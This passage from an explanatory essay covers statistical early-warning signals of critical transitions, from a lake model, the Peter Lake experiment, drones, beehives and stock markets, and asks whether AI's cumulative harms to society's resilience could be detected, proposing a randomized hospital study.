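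An **early-warning signal** is a statistical change, such as slower recovery from small shocks, that can appear before a system crosses a threshold. Researchers can rarely disturb a whole lake and time its recovery, so they usually look for two effects of slower recovery in routine measurements. Successive readings become more alike, because much of one day's disturbance is still there the next day. Readings also vary more widely, because new disturbances arrive before the old ones have faded.

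### The signals in the lake model

Take the lake with b = 0.55 again. When its pollution is at a steady level x, a small disturbance fades at the rate

r = 0.55 − 2x/(1 + x²)²

The first term comes from removal, and the second is the extra recycling that one more unit of phosphorus causes. If small random shocks of constant size keep hitting the lake, the correlation between readings one unit of time apart is e^(−r), and the variance is proportional to 1/r:

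| Inflow a | Clear state | Time for half of a disturbance to fade | One-step correlation | Variance, compared with no inflow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.3 | 0.58 | 1 |
| 0.06 | 0.15 | 2.6 | 0.77 | 2.1 |
| 0.08 | 0.26 | 7.8 | 0.91 | 6.2 |

The first row is an idealization, since pollution cannot fall below zero. At the threshold inflow of about 0.083, r reaches zero and the correlation reaches 1.

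Variance alone is ambiguous, because if it doubles, the lake may be recovering half as fast or the shocks may be 41 percent larger. The size of the shocks does not affect the correlation between successive readings, so a rise in both variance and correlation is better evidence that recovery is slowing. Even then, the cause could be the weather, because a run of wet years also makes successive readings more alike.

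The correlation also depends on the time between readings. *Time scale of resilience loss* points out that this could be a second or a century. If this lake were measured only once every ten units of time, the three correlations would be about 0, 0.07 and 0.41, and the warning would be hard to see until the threshold was close.

Detection also requires a long record. To tell a correlation of 0.58 from one of 0.77 with reasonable confidence, a researcher would need about 120 readings at each level. Reading more often helps only a little, since even continuous measurement would take about 80 units of time at each level. If a unit is a year and the inflow rises by 0.001 a year, the inflow would go from 0.06 to the threshold in 23 years, long before the record was complete. *Warning of a forthcoming collapse of the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation* describes a similar difficulty with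 an ocean current. At one stage of the approach to collapse, 50 years of data would be enough to detect a rise in variance, but detecting a rise in correlation would take about 75.

### Systems that gave a warning

The best field evidence comes from Peter Lake in Michigan, where Carpenter, Cole and colleagues deliberately pushed the food web from one state to another (*Early Warnings of Regime Shifts*, 2011). The lake had many small fish and only 39 adult largemouth bass, which eat small fish. The team added 12 bass in 2008 and 30 more in 2009, and left alone a nearby lake that bass already dominated, for comparison. The bass in Peter Lake bred, and by late August 2009 there were about 1,300 young. As the small fish declined, larger water fleas, which eat algae, became more common.

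The team tracked the algae by measuring their green pigment, chlorophyll, every day in summer. For about five weeks from the end of June 2009, the correlation between successive readings was close to 1. The variance was also much higher than in the comparison lake for most of that summer. The number of small fish did not match that in the comparison lake until about the middle of August 2010, so the signals appeared more than a year before the shift was complete.

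That is less impressive than a year's notice before the shift began, because the food web was already changing in 2009. Carpenter and colleagues did not test whether anyone could still have reversed the change at that point. They also say that they created ideal conditions by applying pressure slowly, taking frequent readings and using a second lake to rule out the weather as a cause. The choice of variable also mattered. *Zooplankton provide early warning of a regime shift* reports that the tiny animals in Peter Lake gave no signal until the third year of the experiment.

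In a society, unlike a lake, people keep correcting problems, which can hide the damage. In *Early warning signals for loss of control*, van Beers, Scheffer and colleagues (2025) studied a small drone that also corrects for damage, flying it 247 times with up to 15 percent of a propeller blade missing. The drone still followed its course almost normally with 10 percent missing, occasionally lost control in demanding conditions at 15 percent, and consistently lost control at about 30 percent.

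The team therefore measured rotor speed instead of the flight path, because rotor speed shows how hard the controller is working. The correlation between successive rotor readings was higher in a damaged drone than in a healthy one 59 percent of the time at 10 percent damage and 76 percent of the time at 15 percent damage, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance. The method needs a healthy baseline, so a society that was already fragile when the measurements began would look normal. It also cannot show how far away the loss of control is.

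### False alarms and missed crashes

Studying only past collapses makes the signals look more reliable than they are. In *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy*, Boettiger and Hastings (2012) simulated 1,000 populations under constant conditions, so none was approaching a threshold. Even so, 266 collapsed by chance. In many of these, variance and correlation rose just before the collapse, because a population that dies out by chance must go through a rapid run of losses, which looks like slowing. Someone who examined only the 266 collapses would wrongly conclude that the signals had detected an approaching threshold.

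The prosecutor's fallacy is to confuse the chance that an innocent person would match the evidence with the chance that a person who matches is innocent. A government looking for signs of collapse could make the same mistake. Suppose a signal appears in 80 percent of societies that are approaching collapse and 20 percent of those that aren't, and that one society in 100 is approaching collapse. Then only about 4 percent of the societies with the signal are approaching collapse.

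In *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions* (2012), Boettiger and Hastings showed that a system's approach to a fold can be difficult to detect. They recommended estimating in advance how often a test would miss a real approach and how often it would raise a false alarm.

Proverbio, Weinans and colleagues (2026), in *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings*, compared temperature records from five Italian beehives that collapsed after a mite infestation with records from five healthy ones. Variance and correlation often rose in the collapsing hives, but they also rose in healthy ones. The team scored each signal by how often it ranked a collapsing hive above a healthy one, so guessing would score 50 percent. With readings every 20 minutes, variance scored 53 percent and correlation 38 percent. A simple fall in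 average temperature did best, at 66 percent. Ten hives are too few for these scores to be precise. In the team's simulations, a year of data never gave a lasting signal, however frequent the readings. Detection took more than four years, which is too long to help a beekeeper.

Stock markets have much longer records. Guttal, Raghavendra and colleagues (2016) examined 115 years of daily figures for the Dow Jones index in *Lack of Critical Slowing Down Suggests that Financial Meltdowns Are Not Critical*. The correlation rose little or not at all before the crashes of 1929, 1987, 2000 and 2008, but the variance rose strongly before all four. Guttal and colleagues infer that the markets were not approaching a threshold and that the shocks had become larger. In the lake model, larger shocks would raise the variance and leave the correlation unchanged.

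Rising variance also gave seven false alarms, and the count of successes is generous, since it includes a rise that ended in May 1927, more than two years before the crash it was counted as predicting. Other signals might do better. *Flickering in Information Spreading Precedes Critical Transitions in Financial Markets*, for example, looks for changes in how information spreads through financial networks. But traders who believed a warning would act on it, which might bring the crash forward or prevent it.

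Researchers have applied the idea to social systems despite these problems. *Below the Surface (2026)* uses it to discuss the resilience of science, but cautions that the indicators have high false-alarm rates and often fail on real data.

### Collapse without warning

*Entropy Collapse* (Truong and Truong, 2025; revised March 2026) argues that one large class of systems gives no warning before collapse. In these systems, popular options become still more popular. Examples include AI models that learn from their own output and institutions that copy one another. In the paper's model, variety collapses when the strength of this feedback, α, exceeds 1/(1 − β), where β is the share of novelty that enters in each round. The paper argues that no slowing comes first because variety drops suddenly rather than gradually.

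However, recovery from disturbances can still slow before a jump, as it does in the lake. The paper's first theorem also implies slowing. While all the options are equally common, a small disturbance is multiplied by α(1 − β) in each round. With β = 0.01, the threshold for α is about 1.01. The factor is about 0.5 when α is 0.5, 0.9 when α is 0.9, and 0.99 when α is 1. Anyone who tracked the share of each option would see recovery almost stop before the collapse.

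Abrams and colleagues point out that critical slowing down, a warning sign of some collapses, does not precede those caused by random shocks or by conditions that change too fast. The spread of AI might change conditions too fast if companies adopt it within a few years while schools and courts need decades to adjust.

### What researchers could measure

None of the obvious records is ideal for tracking AI's effect on society:

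| Record | Length | Reporting bias | Changing definitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI incident databases | Yearly counts since 2012 | Cases that reporters or editors notice are more likely to appear | Databases count different things, and editors add old cases later |
| Power cuts and repair times | Standard US figures since 2013 | Companies need not disclose many software failures | Some figures leave out major storms |
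| Trust surveys | A US question on the federal government since 1958 | Distrustful people may refuse to answer | Moving from interviews to online forms can change the answers |
| Bank stress tests | In the United States since 2009 | Regulators rely on data from the banks | The scenario and the list of banks change |

Recorded AI incidents are rising, but the totals depend on how cases are collected. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives 233 incidents for 2024 and 362 for 2025, a rise of 55 percent. Its figures come from the AI Incident Database, which covers cases in which AI "caused or nearly caused harm" (Our World in Data, 2026). AI News reports that an OECD monitor recorded 435 incidents in January 2026 alone, because it collects cases automatically and more broadly.

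Editorial work also affects the totals. Atherton (2026) reports that the AI Incident Database added 148 entries from May to July 2026, some of them for older events, including a concentrated batch from Kosovo. And if AI use doubled while incidents rose by 55 percent, incidents per use would fall by about 22 percent. Even a perfect count would measure how many shocks occur, not how well society recovers from them.

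Trust surveys have the longest record, but a trend in them is hard to attribute to AI. About three quarters of Americans trusted the federal government most of the time in 1958, and about a fifth did in 2024. Most of that fall happened before 1980. Yearly surveys are also far too infrequent to show whether trust is recovering more slowly from scandals that people forget within months.

Repair times are closer to what the theory requires, provided that researchers compare failures of similar size. Stress tests, which Vredenburgh's banking analogy suggests as a model, are closer still, but someone has to choose which shock to test. The main scenario in the 2022 US bank stress test assumed very low short-term interest rates. A year later, rising rates helped cause the collapse of Silicon Valley Bank, a bank the test had not covered.

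In *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, Schön, Hoffmann and Becker (2025) count lost resilience in social and ecological systems among AI's effects, based on a literature review and six interviews. They acknowledge that the interviews cannot show how common the effects are. They propose replacing companies' self-reporting with standard measures and independent checks, which would make such claims easier to test.

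### A test of falling resilience

Hospitals would be a practical place to start. Suppose a national health service plans to introduce AI for scheduling, scans and supplies in 300 hospitals. It could introduce the AI in half of them, chosen at random, two years before the rest. Researchers would record how long each hospital took to return to its normal number of treatments after a power or computer failure, and compare failures of the same kind and length. They would also record overtime and borrowed staff, because extra work can hide a problem for a while, as it can with the drone's controller.

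If each hospital has two such failures a year, records from the two years before the change and the two years after would cover 600 failures per group in each period. If about two thirds of recovery times are within a factor of 2.2 of the typical time, the study would have roughly an 80 percent chance of detecting a 20 percent slowdown in recovery at the hospitals that made the change first.

A slowdown in those hospitals alone would suggest that dependence on AI was the cause. But disinformation and cyberattacks can affect every hospital, so researchers would also have to compare both groups with their own earlier records. If both had slowed down, the cause might be something in the wider society, but AI would be only one possible cause.

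Ordinary failures reveal little about a catastrophe, so the hospitals should also hold a yearly drill. Staff would simulate losing electricity, networks and AI systems all at once, and work out how many days they could maintain a fixed standard of care. The scenario should stay the same each year so that results are comparable. Power companies, banks and city governments could run similar tests.

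The accumulative hypothesis predicts that, in several of these sectors, recovery will slow or the longest emergency they can survive will get shorter. Suppose AI-driven fraud, cyberattacks and job losses grew for ten years, but recovery slowed by less than 10 percent in every sector and drill results got no worse. That would be strong evidence against the claim that such harms wear down society's resilience. The opposite result would support the claim, but it would not show that a threshold exists or that a collapse would be permanent.

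### If no signal appears

If no warning signals appear, a defender of the accumulative hypothesis could say that the collapse will come without warning, which is a fair reply for some kinds of collapse. The lack of a rise in correlation is evidence only against the version of the hypothesis in which slow pressure pushes society towards a fold, and only if the record is long enough, and its measurements frequent enough, to show a rise.

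Drill results that contradicted the accumulative hypothesis would be harder to explain away, because every version of it requires AI's harms to have reduced the size of the shock society can absorb by the time the trigger arrives. If the drills showed that hospitals, banks and power companies could survive emergencies as large as before, that would count against all of them. A defender might reply that resilience had fallen somewhere else, such as in people's willingness to cooperate with strangers, but would then have to propose a way to measure that.
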